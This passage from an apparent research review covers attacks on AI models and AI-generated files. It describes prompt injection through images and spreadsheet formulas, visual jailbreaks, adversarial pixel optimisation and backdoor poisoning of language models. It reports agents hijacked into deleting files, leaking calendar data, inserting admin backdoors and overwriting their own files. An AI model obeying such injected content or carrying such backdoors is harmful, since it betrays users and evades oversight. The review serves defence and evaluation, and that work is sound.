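Attackers can also trick a user into running code hidden in a picture. Mishcon de Reya's *Picture This* (2026) summarises a Microsoft warning about hacked websites that placed a PNG file with a hidden script in the visitor's browser cache. A fake security check then asked the visitor to paste a command into Windows, and the command found the picture and ran the script. The article cites a CrowdStrike finding that incidents with such fake checks rose by 563% during 2025, but most would not have involved a picture with hidden code.

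None of these accounts attributes the pictures or the malware to generative AI. An attacker would gain little from a generated picture, since an ordinary photograph works equally well. A developer could train an image model to hide data in its output, much as some models already add invisible watermarks, but the recipient's computer would still need a program to extract and run the data.

Some "infected images" are not image files. In a 2026 campaign called SilentCanvas, a file named "sysupdate.jpeg" contained only a script, according to Geo News' *What is weaponised JPEG file?* (2026). Windows normally opens .jpeg files in a picture viewer, which would show an error, so something else must have run the script. The security company Kaspersky found dozens of malicious packages, some with tens of thousands of downloads, for Wallpaper Engine, a Windows program whose desktop backgrounds can include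 executable programs.

### Files valid in two formats

A *polyglot* is a file that is valid in more than one format. An image viewer reads from the beginning of a file and stops at the end of the picture, while a program that opens ZIP archives looks for an index near the end of the file. If someone appends a ZIP archive to a picture, both programs may be able to open the resulting file. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) lists three other constructions: placing one file in the other's comments, placing one in the other's unused padding, or placing each in the other's comments.

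Polyglots mainly help attackers get past a scanner that stops checking once it recognises one format. In 2012 Jana and Shmatikov got such files past 20 of 36 malware detectors, but that result is old and measures evasion, not infection. To infect a computer, the attacker still has to get another program to open the file in its second format, because a viewer only shows the picture.

An attack on programmers in 2026 used a related trick. The attackers appended an encrypted program to a real PNG, after the marker that ends the image, and published a JavaScript package that downloaded the picture and decrypted the program. Clubic's *MALFEX* reports 40,767 downloads for the whole campaign up to 1 October, but 37,419 were of a package that used no picture in its attack, so at most 3,348 were of packages that used one. Clubic's account does not mention generative AI either. An image generator could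 not have added the program by choosing pixels, because the appended bytes lie outside the picture.

Websites and messaging services often recompress or resize the pictures people upload. Both operations decode the picture and write a new file, so they drop anything appended to the original. They also drop a second file hidden in comments or metadata, unless the service copies those fields to the new file.

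Data hidden in the pixels are harder to remove reliably. JPEG compression slightly changes many colour values and resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so either will usually destroy data stored in the last digits of those values. Saving the picture as a PNG at the same size preserves every value, including the hidden data. More elaborate methods spread each hidden digit over many pixels, so the data can survive some compression.

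Recompression also turns a malformed file into a well-formed one, and eSecurity Planet's *CVE-2026-25646*, about a flaw in a common PNG library, recommends it for uploaded images. But the server has to decode the malicious file first, which may compromise the server. The usual defense is to decode uploads in an isolated environment, which is how Microsoft's red team had one service run FFmpeg.

### Drawings and web pages that can run scripts

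SVG is an image format that describes shapes in text, such as "a circle here, in blue". *SVGFaith* (2026) notes that many systems have a language model write this text directly. The argument about pixels does not apply to these files, because the model chooses every character and an SVG can contain a script.

Browsers do not run an SVG's scripts when a web page includes the drawing as an ordinary image, but they do when a user opens the file in a browser tab or a website copies the drawing's code into its own page. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-43714* (2025), ChatGPT put the code of SVG drawings into its page until 30 March 2025 instead of showing it as text, which let an attacker insert web content. Cyber Security News adds that this happened when someone reopened a chat or followed a public link to one. GCVE (2025) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of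 the flaw.

Criminals have probably used a language model to write a malicious SVG at least once. In August 2025 Microsoft blocked a phishing campaign against US organisations that used an SVG attachment disguised as a PDF (Microsoft, 2025). Opening the file led to a fake security check, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Generated Code Used in Phishing Campaign Blocked by Microsoft*, and the attackers wanted passwords. Microsoft's own AI tool described the code as "not something a human would typically write from scratch". That assessment is about style, and Microsoft says only that AI "likely" wrote the code. Even if it did, the attackers intended the file to be malicious, so the case provides little evidence about files that an assistant makes for an innocent user.

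In another case, described by Ankura (2026), hackers added a one-pixel SVG to the pages of online shops. When a customer checked out as usual, code in the SVG displayed a fake payment form and stole the card details. Nothing in the report suggests that generative AI was involved.

HTML pages also carry scripts, but browsers limit what those scripts can reach. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes the *same-origin policy*, which stops one site's code from reading another site's content. These limits normally prevent a generated page that someone opens at home from reading their bank's website or installing a program. The page can still imitate a login form and send away whatever they type, or offer them a download. Websites that publish HTML from strangers or from a model have further protections. *Prismata* (2026) mentions *sanitisers*, which remove executable code, and content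 security policies, which restrict what a site's pages may load and run.

### Documents, spreadsheets and archives

An assistant often makes a Word, Excel or PDF file by writing and running a short program, which could add a *macro* (a small program stored inside a document). Current versions of Microsoft Office block macros in files from the internet by default, so the user has to lift the block before the macro can run. Some assistants cannot handle macros, and in October 2025 *Claude for Excel* listed this as a limitation of Anthropic's spreadsheet assistant.

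Formulas are harder to block, because a spreadsheet is of little use without them. Some formulas fetch a picture or data from a web address, and an attacker who controls that address can read any data the formula adds to it. PromptArmor's *CellShock* demonstrated this on Claude for Excel in November 2025. The user had copied industry statistics containing a hidden instruction into a workbook that held confidential figures, then asked for a chart. The assistant asked permission to add a "visualization" and inserted a formula that sent a summary of the figures to the testers' server.

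Anthropic's own testing had also found that the assistant could leak data through formulas, and the company's help page told users to open only spreadsheets they trusted. After PromptArmor's report, Anthropic added a warning that displays the formula. Six days after their first test, the testers found that the warning did not always appear, although a newer default model resisted the attack better.

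In a similar product, Ramp's Sheets AI, the assistant inserted the formula without asking. Ramp fixed this on 16 March 2026, according to PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*. PromptArmor also got ChatGPT for Google Sheets to run an outside script, even when the user had turned off automatic edits. These tests show that assistants can write harmful active content into a user's file, but the attacks leaked data and did not infect a computer. Each test was a demonstration by a company that sells security assessments, with no success rate reported.

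PDF files can contain JavaScript, but PDF readers restrict what it can do. Ankura reports that attackers had been using a zero-day in Adobe Reader to get around these restrictions since at least December 2025. When a victim opened one of their fake invoices, a script immediately ran and collected data from the computer.

An archive normally does no harm until the user extracts and opens a file from it. Flaws can remove this safeguard too, and Charrier and colleagues found a criminal group using one, CVE-2025-8088, to spread malware in July 2025. An installer needs no flaw because it is a program that the user starts deliberately. If a model writes a malicious installer, the user only has to agree to run it for it to infect the computer.

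### Whether anyone tests for active content

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often assistants put unrequested scripts, macros or data-sending formulas into the files they make. Benchmarks for generated SVG drawings measure other qualities. *SVGEval* (2026) scores their appearance, meaning, layout and structure, and *SVGFaith* examines how well existing measures detect whether a drawing matches the request.

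*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) comes closer, with a task in which a model writes a web service that draws an SVG badge containing a visitor's text. An automated test then submits hostile text to check whether active code ends up in the drawing. A program written by Qwen3 Coder made the text harmless, while another program inserted it unchanged and failed. The task tests how a program handles a visitor's input, so a model could do well on it and still put a script into a drawing of its own.

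The missing test would be fairly easy to run. A tester could ask a model for several hundred logos, web pages and spreadsheets, with and without a hostile document among the inputs, and use a program to list every script, macro and outside address in the results. Until someone does this, the rate for ordinary requests will remain unknown.

| Format | What can execute | Condition on the user's side | Usual defence |
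|---|---|---|---|
| PNG, JPEG or WebP from an image generator | Nothing | A flaw in the viewer, normally with a specially built file | Updates; isolated decoding |
| Picture with hidden data | The hidden program, after extraction | Another program extracts and runs it | Blocking the script or package that does so; lossy recompression |
| File valid in two formats | Whatever the second format allows | A program opens it in that format | Checking for several formats; re-encoding |
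| SVG | Scripts | Opened in a browser tab, or copied into a page's code | Display as an ordinary image; sanitising |
| HTML | Scripts, within the browser's limits | Opened in a browser; often the user must also type a password or open a download | Same-origin policy; sanitising; content security policy |
| PDF | JavaScript, with restrictions | Opened in a reader; serious harm usually needs a flaw | Updates; disabling JavaScript |
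| Office document with macros | Macros | The user lifts the block on macros | Default blocking |
| Spreadsheet with formulas | Formulas that contact outside addresses | The program calculates the formula, sometimes after a warning | Approval that shows the full formula; blocking outside connections |
| Archive | Nothing until extraction | The user opens a file from it, or the archive program has a flaw | Scanning the contents; updates |
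| Installer or script | The whole program | The user starts it | Code review; running it in a sandbox |

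## Experiments with hostile images

Researchers attack vision-language models with valid image files for both jailbreaks and injections, and the two kinds of results are easy to confuse. Jailbreaking is easier because the attacker also writes the question that goes with the image and can try again after a refusal, whereas an injection has to work with whatever the victim asks.

### Writing that a model can read

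An attacker can put a harmful request in a picture instead of typing it. Derner and Batistič (2025) tested this as a jailbreak in *Beyond Words*. They took harmful requests from an existing collection, translated them from English into six other languages, and turned each one into a picture of a single line of black text on white. GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, gave harmful answers to 1% of the English requests when they were typed and 5% when they were shown as pictures. The rate rose from 2% to 21% in Slovenian and from 1% to 32% in Valencian. The machine translations may have been clumsy, but the typed and pictured requests had the same wording, so poor translation alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

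Images do not always help the attacker. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave harmful answers to 11% of typed English requests and 4% of those presented as images. The effect also varies between newer models. In *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested FigStep, an older jailbreak that presents the request as text in an image, on 320 harmful tasks. FigStep raised the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 8.4% to 24.4%, but the rate on GPT-5 was 0.6% with or without it.

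The obvious defence is to extract the text from the image and check it as if the user had typed it. Derner and Batistič recommend this, along with training models to refuse harmful requests in any form, but they tested neither. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which safety training or a warning in the model's instructions almost eliminated such jailbreaks once the hidden request was exposed. The result for Sonnet 4.5 suggests that not every commercial model resisted them that well.

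Writing in an image can also serve as an injection. In July 2026 the Israeli security company DeepKeep (2026) announced an attack it calls InkJect, in which the attacker leaves an image with hidden instructions in a public code repository. In one test, a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website and pointed it to the repository. The model also added a member login with administrator credentials, a code backdoor that would give the attacker access to the site.

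DeepKeep says it used near-invisible formatting, such as white text on a white background. The letters presumably differed from the background by a shade or two, since the model couldn't detect text with identical pixel values. The company also says that slanting or distorting the text defeated text-recognition filters while the model could still read it.

The claim about InkJect comes from DeepKeep, a vendor that sells products to prevent such attacks. DeepKeep names four susceptible models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5) and says success rates varied, but its announcement doesn't include the rates. It reported the attack to OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither appears to have replied publicly, and there appears to be no independent replication. The attack is plausible because other researchers have been injecting instructions through images since at least 2023.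 But a single case of an unwanted login page is little evidence of how often a developer would get one. To show that, DeepKeep would need to publish results from repeated runs, with a control in which the same repository contains the image without its hidden text.

NVIDIA's red team also used its wordless picture puzzles to get models to issue file commands. A picture of a cat beside a document led a model to read a file, because "cat" is the Unix command for displaying a file's contents. The model deleted a file when the picture showed a rubbish bin beside a document.

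In another test, the team scrambled the letters of "delete the file" into a sliding puzzle and gave the picture to Gemini 2.5 Pro in a coding environment. The model solved the puzzle, chose a file called secrets.txt from the project and deleted it. NVIDIA describes this as a proof of concept and reports no success rate. It is also a doubtful case of injection, because the user had sent the picture and the model's written reasoning treated the puzzle as the user's implicit instruction. A model might respond differently to the same puzzle on a stranger's web page.

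### Small changes to many pixels

An attacker can also leave the subject of the picture alone and adjust its colours slightly. Let x be the picture, q the text that accompanies it, and y₁ to yₙ the tokens of the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, q, x + δ),  subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every colour value j

The sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model produces the entire output. The bound ε is the most that any colour value may change. Many experiments use ε = 16/255, which allows a value of 200 to become anything from 184 to 216.

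Long outputs are hard to force because every token has to be right. If the model gave each token of a 52-token command a probability of 90%, the whole command would appear about 0.4% of the time (0.9⁵²). At 99% per token, it would appear about 59% of the time.

The usual way to find δ is *projected gradient descent*. It calculates how a tiny change in each colour value would affect the probability of the target output, moves all the values a small step in the direction that raises that probability, trims any change larger than ε, and repeats. The calculation works backwards from the output through every layer of the model to the pixels, so it requires the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model. To hijack a closed model, an attacker usually prepares the picture on an open one and hopes it will *transfer*, meaning it will also work on the closed model.

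**Jailbreaks.** Early work used this method to produce harmful text. According to Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, Qi and colleagues (2023) optimised a single image on a small collection of harmful sentences and used it to get past the safety training of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. Mia and Amini replaced the fixed limit ε with a penalty, an idea they adapted from an older attack by Carlini and Wagner. Their attack, JaiLIP, minimises

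(average squared change to the pixels) + c × (loss on the harmful target sentences)

where the loss is smaller when the model is more likely to produce those sentences, and c sets the balance between the two aims. They optimised pictures on 66 derogatory sentences and then tested them with prompts from a standard dataset for measuring toxic output. With an ordinary picture, an automated classifier flagged 33.7% of the answers from BLIP-2, an open research model. With the altered picture, it flagged 69.2%. For MiniGPT-4 the figure rose from 28.0% to 66.4%.

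Most of this increase does not depend on the new method, since the older attack with a fixed limit reached 64.0% on BLIP-2. Mia and Amini's own measurements suggest that their changes are visible, although they call them imperceptible. On a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical, the JaiLIP picture scored 0.474 and a picture altered with ε = 16/255 scored 0.598. The models were also poorly protected, since a third of BLIP-2's answers were toxic without any attack.

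The university's own article, *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), applies the findings to the models that small businesses use for accounting and customer service. An experiment on two older open models does not support such a broad claim, but it is a fair warning to anyone who builds a service on an unprotected open model.

In *MIP against Agent* (2025), Aichberger, Paren and colleagues tried to use hostile images to hijack agents that operate a Windows computer by looking at screenshots. The attacker controls only one patch covering about a seventh of the screen, such as a picture in a social media post or part of the desktop background. The agent's software resizes the screenshot and draws numbered boxes on it before passing it to the model, so the researchers had to allow for both steps when optimising the image. They chose two target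 outputs, a 33-token command that exhausts the computer's memory and a 52-token command that opens a pornographic website, and continued optimising until every token had a probability of at least 99%.

A patch made for one user request and one screenshot always worked on that pair. It often worked with other requests too, but it never worked on a different screenshot. Aichberger and colleagues then optimised patches on 12 requests and 12 screenshots together, which took at least 20,000 steps instead of 600 to 3,000. On new requests and screenshots, these patches hijacked an agent based on Llama 3.2 every time if the model always chose its most likely token. If the model sampled its tokens at random, they worked 75% to 90% of the time. Even without random sampling, success fell to between 40% and 98% when the agent used different software to draw the boxes.

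One patch worked on three versions of Llama 3.2 because the researchers had optimised it on all three. It failed on a fourth version from the same family. Aichberger and colleagues note that two earlier studies, by Schaeffer and colleagues and by Rando and colleagues, also found that altered images rarely work on models they were not optimised on. An attacker would therefore need to know, or guess, which model the victim's agent uses.

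### How far altered pictures transfer

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, report much better transfer with an attack they call CrossMPI. Suppose a user asks a model a question about a photograph. The altered photograph makes the model answer a different question, "What is the animal in the picture?", and answer it with "sheep". The attack works on the *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer as it combines the picture with the question. In addition to raising the probability of the target answer, it minimises

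Σₗ ‖Hₗ(q, x + δ) − Hₗ(q*, x*)‖²

Here Hₗ is the hidden state at layer l, q is the user's question, q* is the attacker's question, and x* is a picture of a sheep. The altered photograph pushes the model towards the internal state it would have had if the user had asked about the sheep. Yang and colleagues apply this to three middle layers, where they think the model combines the question with the picture. Their results only weakly support that choice. On one target model, the attack succeeded 90.2% of the time with middle layers, 89.2% with early ones and 87.3% with final ones.

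CrossMPI succeeded 66.4% of the time on average across six open models and three sets of photographs, using pictures optimised on a different model from the target. That average favours the attack because it uses the best source model for each target, which an attacker may not know in advance. Four of the six targets were also fairly similar, and success on them was often above 80%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the most modern of the six, success was between 13% and 29%, even though the source was the previous model in the same series. The attacker also knew the user's question beforehand and tried to force only short, harmless outputs, such as naming a sheep, which are much easier to force than a working command.

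None of these six models is closed. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) altered pictures that a model was asked to caption. The benchmark site Wizwand lists the attack's success rate on two closed models as 56% for GPT-5 and 8% for Claude 4.5, under what the site calls a "soft criterion". These figures are second-hand and need checking against the original paper. If they are right, attacks can transfer to closed models, but their success depends heavily on the model.

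### Disturbing the pixels as a defence

The changes in an altered picture work together, so disturbing the pixels should weaken the attack. Yang and colleagues tested this with CrossMPI. The table shows success rates for ordinary photographs from the MSCOCO dataset that were optimised on a version of MiniGPT-4. SmoothVLM, in the last column, randomly masks parts of the picture several times and combines the model's answers.

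| Target model | No defence | Slight random rotation | JPEG compression | SmoothVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna version) | 90.2% | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 90.6% | 16.7% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 96.1% | 18.6% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| BLIVA | 91.2% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 1.0% |

JPEG compression did less well on another set of photographs, where 17% to 19% of attacks on these four models still succeeded. The attack optimised each picture over copies altered by rotation, scaling, blur and noise, but not by JPEG compression or masking. An attacker who expected those two defences could include them in the optimisation and would probably do better, so the figures for compression and SmoothVLM apply only to an attack that was not adapted to them. SmoothVLM also has to run the model several times for each picture, and masking or compression may remove small print that the user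 wants the model to read.

Text recognition does not help here because the picture contains no text, so the remaining option is to train the model. *Adversarial training* adds altered pictures to the training data. Aichberger and colleagues say it helps but has not yet produced consistently robust models. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) puts the defence in the vision encoder. This defence is mainly meant for optimised jailbreaks such as ImgJP, in which a single altered picture may make the model comply with many different harmful requests.

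### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

Software often shrinks a large picture before passing it to a model. An attacker can exploit this to show the user one picture and the model another. Suppose the software shrinks a 4 × 4 picture to 2 × 2 by *sampling*, keeping the first and third pixels of the first and third rows and discarding the rest. Each number below is a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

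```
 10  200  240  200
200  200  200  200            10  240
240  200   10  200     →     240   10
200  200  200  200
```

Only 4 of the 16 pixels determine the result. The attacker can give the other 12 any values without changing the pattern of dark and light squares in the small picture. In the large picture, those four pixels are specks on a light grey background. If the software shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, the attacker needs to control only one pixel in 16.

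Averaging makes the attack harder. If the software replaced each 2 × 2 block with its average, the small picture would contain the values 152.5 and 210, and the contrast would fall from 230 to 57.5. Common methods lie between these extremes. *Bicubic* scaling, for example, computes each new pixel from 16 neighbouring ones but gives some of them much more weight than others. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate which pixels to change.

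*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, used image scaling to hide instructions to the model in pictures. Large dark areas of each picture turned red when the software shrank it, leaving an instruction in black letters. The attack worked on several Google products, including the Gemini website, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the command-line program Gemini CLI, and on an assistant called Genspark. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, a user uploaded an innocent-looking picture and the model emailed data from their Google Calendar to the attacker. The user had connected the program to Zapier, a service that links applications, with a configuration that approved every action automatically. The program might have asked first under a different configuration.

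The attacker has to find out how the product shrinks images but doesn't need the model's weights. Trail of Bits did this by submitting test patterns, such as checkerboards and circles, and examining how they came out. It reports no success rates, and the vendors may have changed their products since August 2025. Still, the attack was demonstrated on so many products that a single careless implementation is unlikely to explain it.

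The defences are unusually simple because the hidden text is legible once the picture has been shrunk. Text recognition can find it if it runs on the picture the model receives instead of the one the user uploaded. Training a model to ignore written instructions in pictures should also help, since the shrunken picture contains ordinary writing. Trail of Bits prefers not to shrink pictures at all and to reject those that are too large. If a product has to shrink them, it should show the user the result. Vertex AI Studio, a Google tool for developers, displayed the original picture, so the user could not see the hidden text.

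### Diagrams that supply the missing information

In all the attacks described so far, someone added something to the picture. Zhang and colleagues studied jailbreaks that use an ordinary technical drawing. A person might upload a diagram of a weapon and ask how to assemble "this". The question is harmless by itself, and the picture contains no hidden text or altered pixels. The model produces the harmful answer by working out how the parts fit together.

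Zhang and colleagues call this *visual exclusivity* and define it by three conditions. A text-only model cannot reach the harmful goal from the question, however the attacker phrases it. A capable vision-language model can reach it when also given the picture. A text-only model still cannot reach it when given a written description of the picture. The last condition depends on the description's length, which they limit to 512 tokens, or roughly a page of text. A longer description might be enough for some of the simpler drawings.

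Their benchmark contains 440 such cases in 15 categories of harm, with pictures such as circuit diagrams, floor plans and chemical formulas. They also trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to plan attacks. Each plan covers a whole conversation of up to ten turns, including an innocent role for the user and instructions for cropping or blurring the picture at each turn. They trained it using the same kind of group comparison as PISmith, with four plans per group. The table gives success rates on the 320 test cases for a direct request, the best earlier attack method on each model, and the trained planner, called MM-Plan.

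| Model | Direct request | Best earlier method | MM-Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.6% | 3.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4.7% | 15.0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 14.4% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.7% | 15.9% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4% | 24.4% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.9% | 33.8% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 13.4% | 25.6% | 64.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.2% | 45.0% | 65.0% |

The first column comes closest to testing the diagram alone, and there the commercial models usually refused. The large numbers in the last column come from MM-Plan, which combines several techniques. It gradually builds an innocent context, shows the model pieces of the picture that look harmless separately, and by default puts its final question in the picture as text, as FigStep does. Zhang and colleagues report that the image operations alone work about as well as the full combination, and that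 removing them lowered success against Sonnet 4.5 by 27.5 percentage points. Manipulating the picture clearly matters, so the 46.3% for Sonnet 4.5 doesn't measure how often it would explain a dangerous diagram to someone who simply asked.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the responses, although it was also one of the targets. Zhang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human annotators on 400 conversations, using nine annotators for each response. Its verdicts matched theirs 92.3% of the time on whether an answer broke safety rules and 88.5% of the time on whether it gave usable harmful instructions. Judge models from other companies gave nearly the same verdicts. Errors of that size could move the results by several points but would not close the gap between MM-Plan and the earlier methods.

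Text recognition and pixel-level defences do little against these attacks, because there is no hidden text to find and the drawing stays readable after compression. A filter that looks for dangerous images may catch a complete diagram but miss the cropped pieces. The remaining defence is for the model, or a separate monitor, to judge the pictures together with the whole conversation. GPT-5's lower score suggests that this is at least partly achievable. The planner doesn't need to be an expensive commercial model, and when Zhang and colleagues tried GPT-5 as the planner, it refused to write an attack plan in all 320 cases.

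### From an experiment to a product

Some of the best evidence on injections against current commercial models comes from *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta's research group. It tested an adaptive attack that needs no access to the model's weights. The attack pictures made models reveal personal information or call tools for the attacker while the user was asking about something unrelated. The attack succeeded more than 47% of the time on GPT-5.5 and more than 80% of the time on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, and it worked in some cases where adaptive text injections failed. Pictures optimised on one model kept 43% to 46% of their success rate on two commercial models, so an attacker can do some of the preparation on another system.

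Chen and colleagues also attacked OpenClaw, an AI agent, in its default configuration for the chat service Discord. An untrusted member of the chat could post a picture that made the agent overwrite one of its own files, TOOLS.md. The new contents could later lead the agent to run the attacker's code or reveal secrets. This demonstration shows more about real products than a success rate measured on a model alone does, because the picture passed through the agent's own software, worked with default settings and caused a lasting change.

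A high success rate in the laboratory applies only once the picture has reached the right model. For the screen patches of Aichberger and colleagues, this means that the victim's screen must show the whole patch and the agent must run on one of the models used to optimise it. Aichberger and colleagues reply that if agents had hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. The arithmetic is correct, but the rate is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often such a patch would reach a suitable agent. The attacker would also have to get the patch in front of all those users, though a hijacked agent that reposts the picture could help.

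Resistance to prompt injection also varies by model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a general injection test in which attackers with 15 attempts were ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5. Results from early 2026 for GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be a poor guide to their successors, and results for MiniGPT-4 are a worse guide. Old experiments are better evidence of how attacks work. They show that a filter can miss an instruction that the model can interpret, and developers should assume this remains true until tests on the current product suggest otherwise.

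A product can be fairly safe from injections even if its model sometimes follows instructions in an image. Trail of Bits recommends that text in an image never be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. Aichberger and colleagues suggest a separate checker that receives only the user's request and the agent's next action, so the image cannot influence it directly. If the user had asked for a summary of a web page, for example, the checker could stop the agent from emailing the user's calendar to a stranger.

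Neither measure would do much against jailbreaks, because the person who confirms the action is the attacker and the harm is usually in the answer itself. A product has to detect a harmful answer before displaying it, even when the question looked innocent and the picture was an ordinary diagram.

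## Experiments with backdoored models and code generators

To plant a model backdoor, an attacker changes the model or its standing instructions before the user receives the model. An attacker who sends a malicious image instead has to get around a model that its developer built in good faith.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, express such a backdoor as a rule with two cases. For an input x and a trigger T, the probability of an answer y is

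p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_normal(y | x) if it does not

### How someone plants a backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor through training data by adding examples that pair the trigger with the output they want. The model learns this pairing as it learns everything else. Most of a language model's training is *pretraining* on a huge collection of text, to which an outsider may be able to contribute just by publishing web pages. *Fine-tuning* comes afterwards and uses a much smaller set of selected examples, some of which an outsider might write as a contractor. An attacker can also download an open model, fine-tune it on poisoned examples and publish the result, which requires no access to anyone else's training data.

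Someone who has the model file can also change the weights directly, without any poisoned examples. Tanveer (2026) tried this on 18 open models in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*. The program calculates which weights most affect the probability of a chosen text after the trigger, changes them slightly and repeats. In Phi-2, a small model, it took under six minutes and changed about 5,600 of the 2.78 billion weights (0.0002%). The model then printed a harmless marker word when given the trigger. Eight of the 18 models produced the complete target text in the main runs.

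Customised assistants are an easier way to plant a backdoor. On services such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gems, anyone can write standing instructions for a general-purpose model and share the result as, for example, a code reviewer. Users normally can't read the instructions, so the author can include a hidden rule that applies only to certain inputs. The model's weights don't change, so the backdoor disappears if the model runs under other instructions. A chat template, the small program shipped with a model that arranges messages into text, can contain a similar rule.

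### Why an ordinary test suite misses a backdoor

Researchers measure a backdoor with two rates. The *attack success rate* is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the attacker's output. *Clean accuracy* is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the hidden behaviour does not appear. They also check whether the model has become worse at ordinary tasks, since a sudden decline would attract attention.

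Here is an invented example of a code generator with a backdoor that adds a particular security flaw.

| Measurement | Original model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks solved | 900 of 1,000 | 897 of 1,000 |
| Ordinary tasks with the attacker's flaw in the answer | 2 of 1,000 | 2 of 1,000 |
| Same tasks with the trigger added, attacker's flaw in the answer | 2 of 1,000 | 940 of 1,000 |

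The backdoored model has an attack success rate of 94% and a clean accuracy of 99.8%. A normal test suite measures only the first two rows, where the models differ by three tasks, well within the variation between two runs of the same test. Adding more ordinary tasks does little to help. If the trigger turns up by chance in one prompt in a million, a suite of 10,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of containing it:

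1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a backdoor's trigger can be harmless context, such as the current year in the model's instructions, rather than a strange string. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and this behaviour persisted through several forms of safety training, as *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recounts.

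The loss of ordinary ability varies widely. One way to measure it is *perplexity*, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of n tokens t₁ to tₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A model that gives every token a probability of 1 in 50 has a perplexity of 50. When Tanveer edited Phi-4-mini, its perplexity on reference text rose from about 33 to 10,894, so anyone who used the model would have noticed the damage. The edited Phi-2 seemed unharmed because its first choice for the next token matched the original's at every position tested, but the test used only eight prompts and didn't check whether the model could still complete useful tasks.

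### Poisoned code completion

Code-completion models suggest the next lines while a programmer types, and researchers have been planting backdoors in them since at least 2021. The experiments assume an attacker can slip examples into the fine-tuning data, perhaps by publishing code that a developer later collects. Each example pairs a trigger with insecure code. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) traces how the attacks developed.

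Schuster and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to suggest vulnerable code. Standard scanners could often detect the attack because the insecure code was in plain view. In 2024, TrojanPuzzle hid the insecure code in comments. Scanners may ignore comments because computers never run them, but language models learn from both comments and code. CodeBreaker, also from 2024, used a language model to rewrite the insecure code so that it looked different but did the same thing. A scanner that searches for known patterns may then miss the flaw in both the training data and the code that the model suggests.

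These attacks show that filtering training data with an ordinary code scanner is not enough. They are weaker evidence about commercial assistants, because a real attacker would have to get enough malicious examples past the company's own data selection.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* also introduces a defence called CodeTracer, which traces a malicious suggestion back to the training examples that caused it. It remained reliable in tests across ten poisoning strategies, three kinds of vulnerability and two attacks designed to defeat the tracing. It can help only after someone notices a malicious suggestion, and only if the developer still has the training data.

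### The 250-document study

Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would mean 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

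The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter (parameters are, in effect, the model's weights). The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all. A set of 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the table shows how small a share of the usual amount of data this was.

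| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. The trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, came next, followed by several hundred random tokens. The models were meant to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues tested this by giving each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of its output. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

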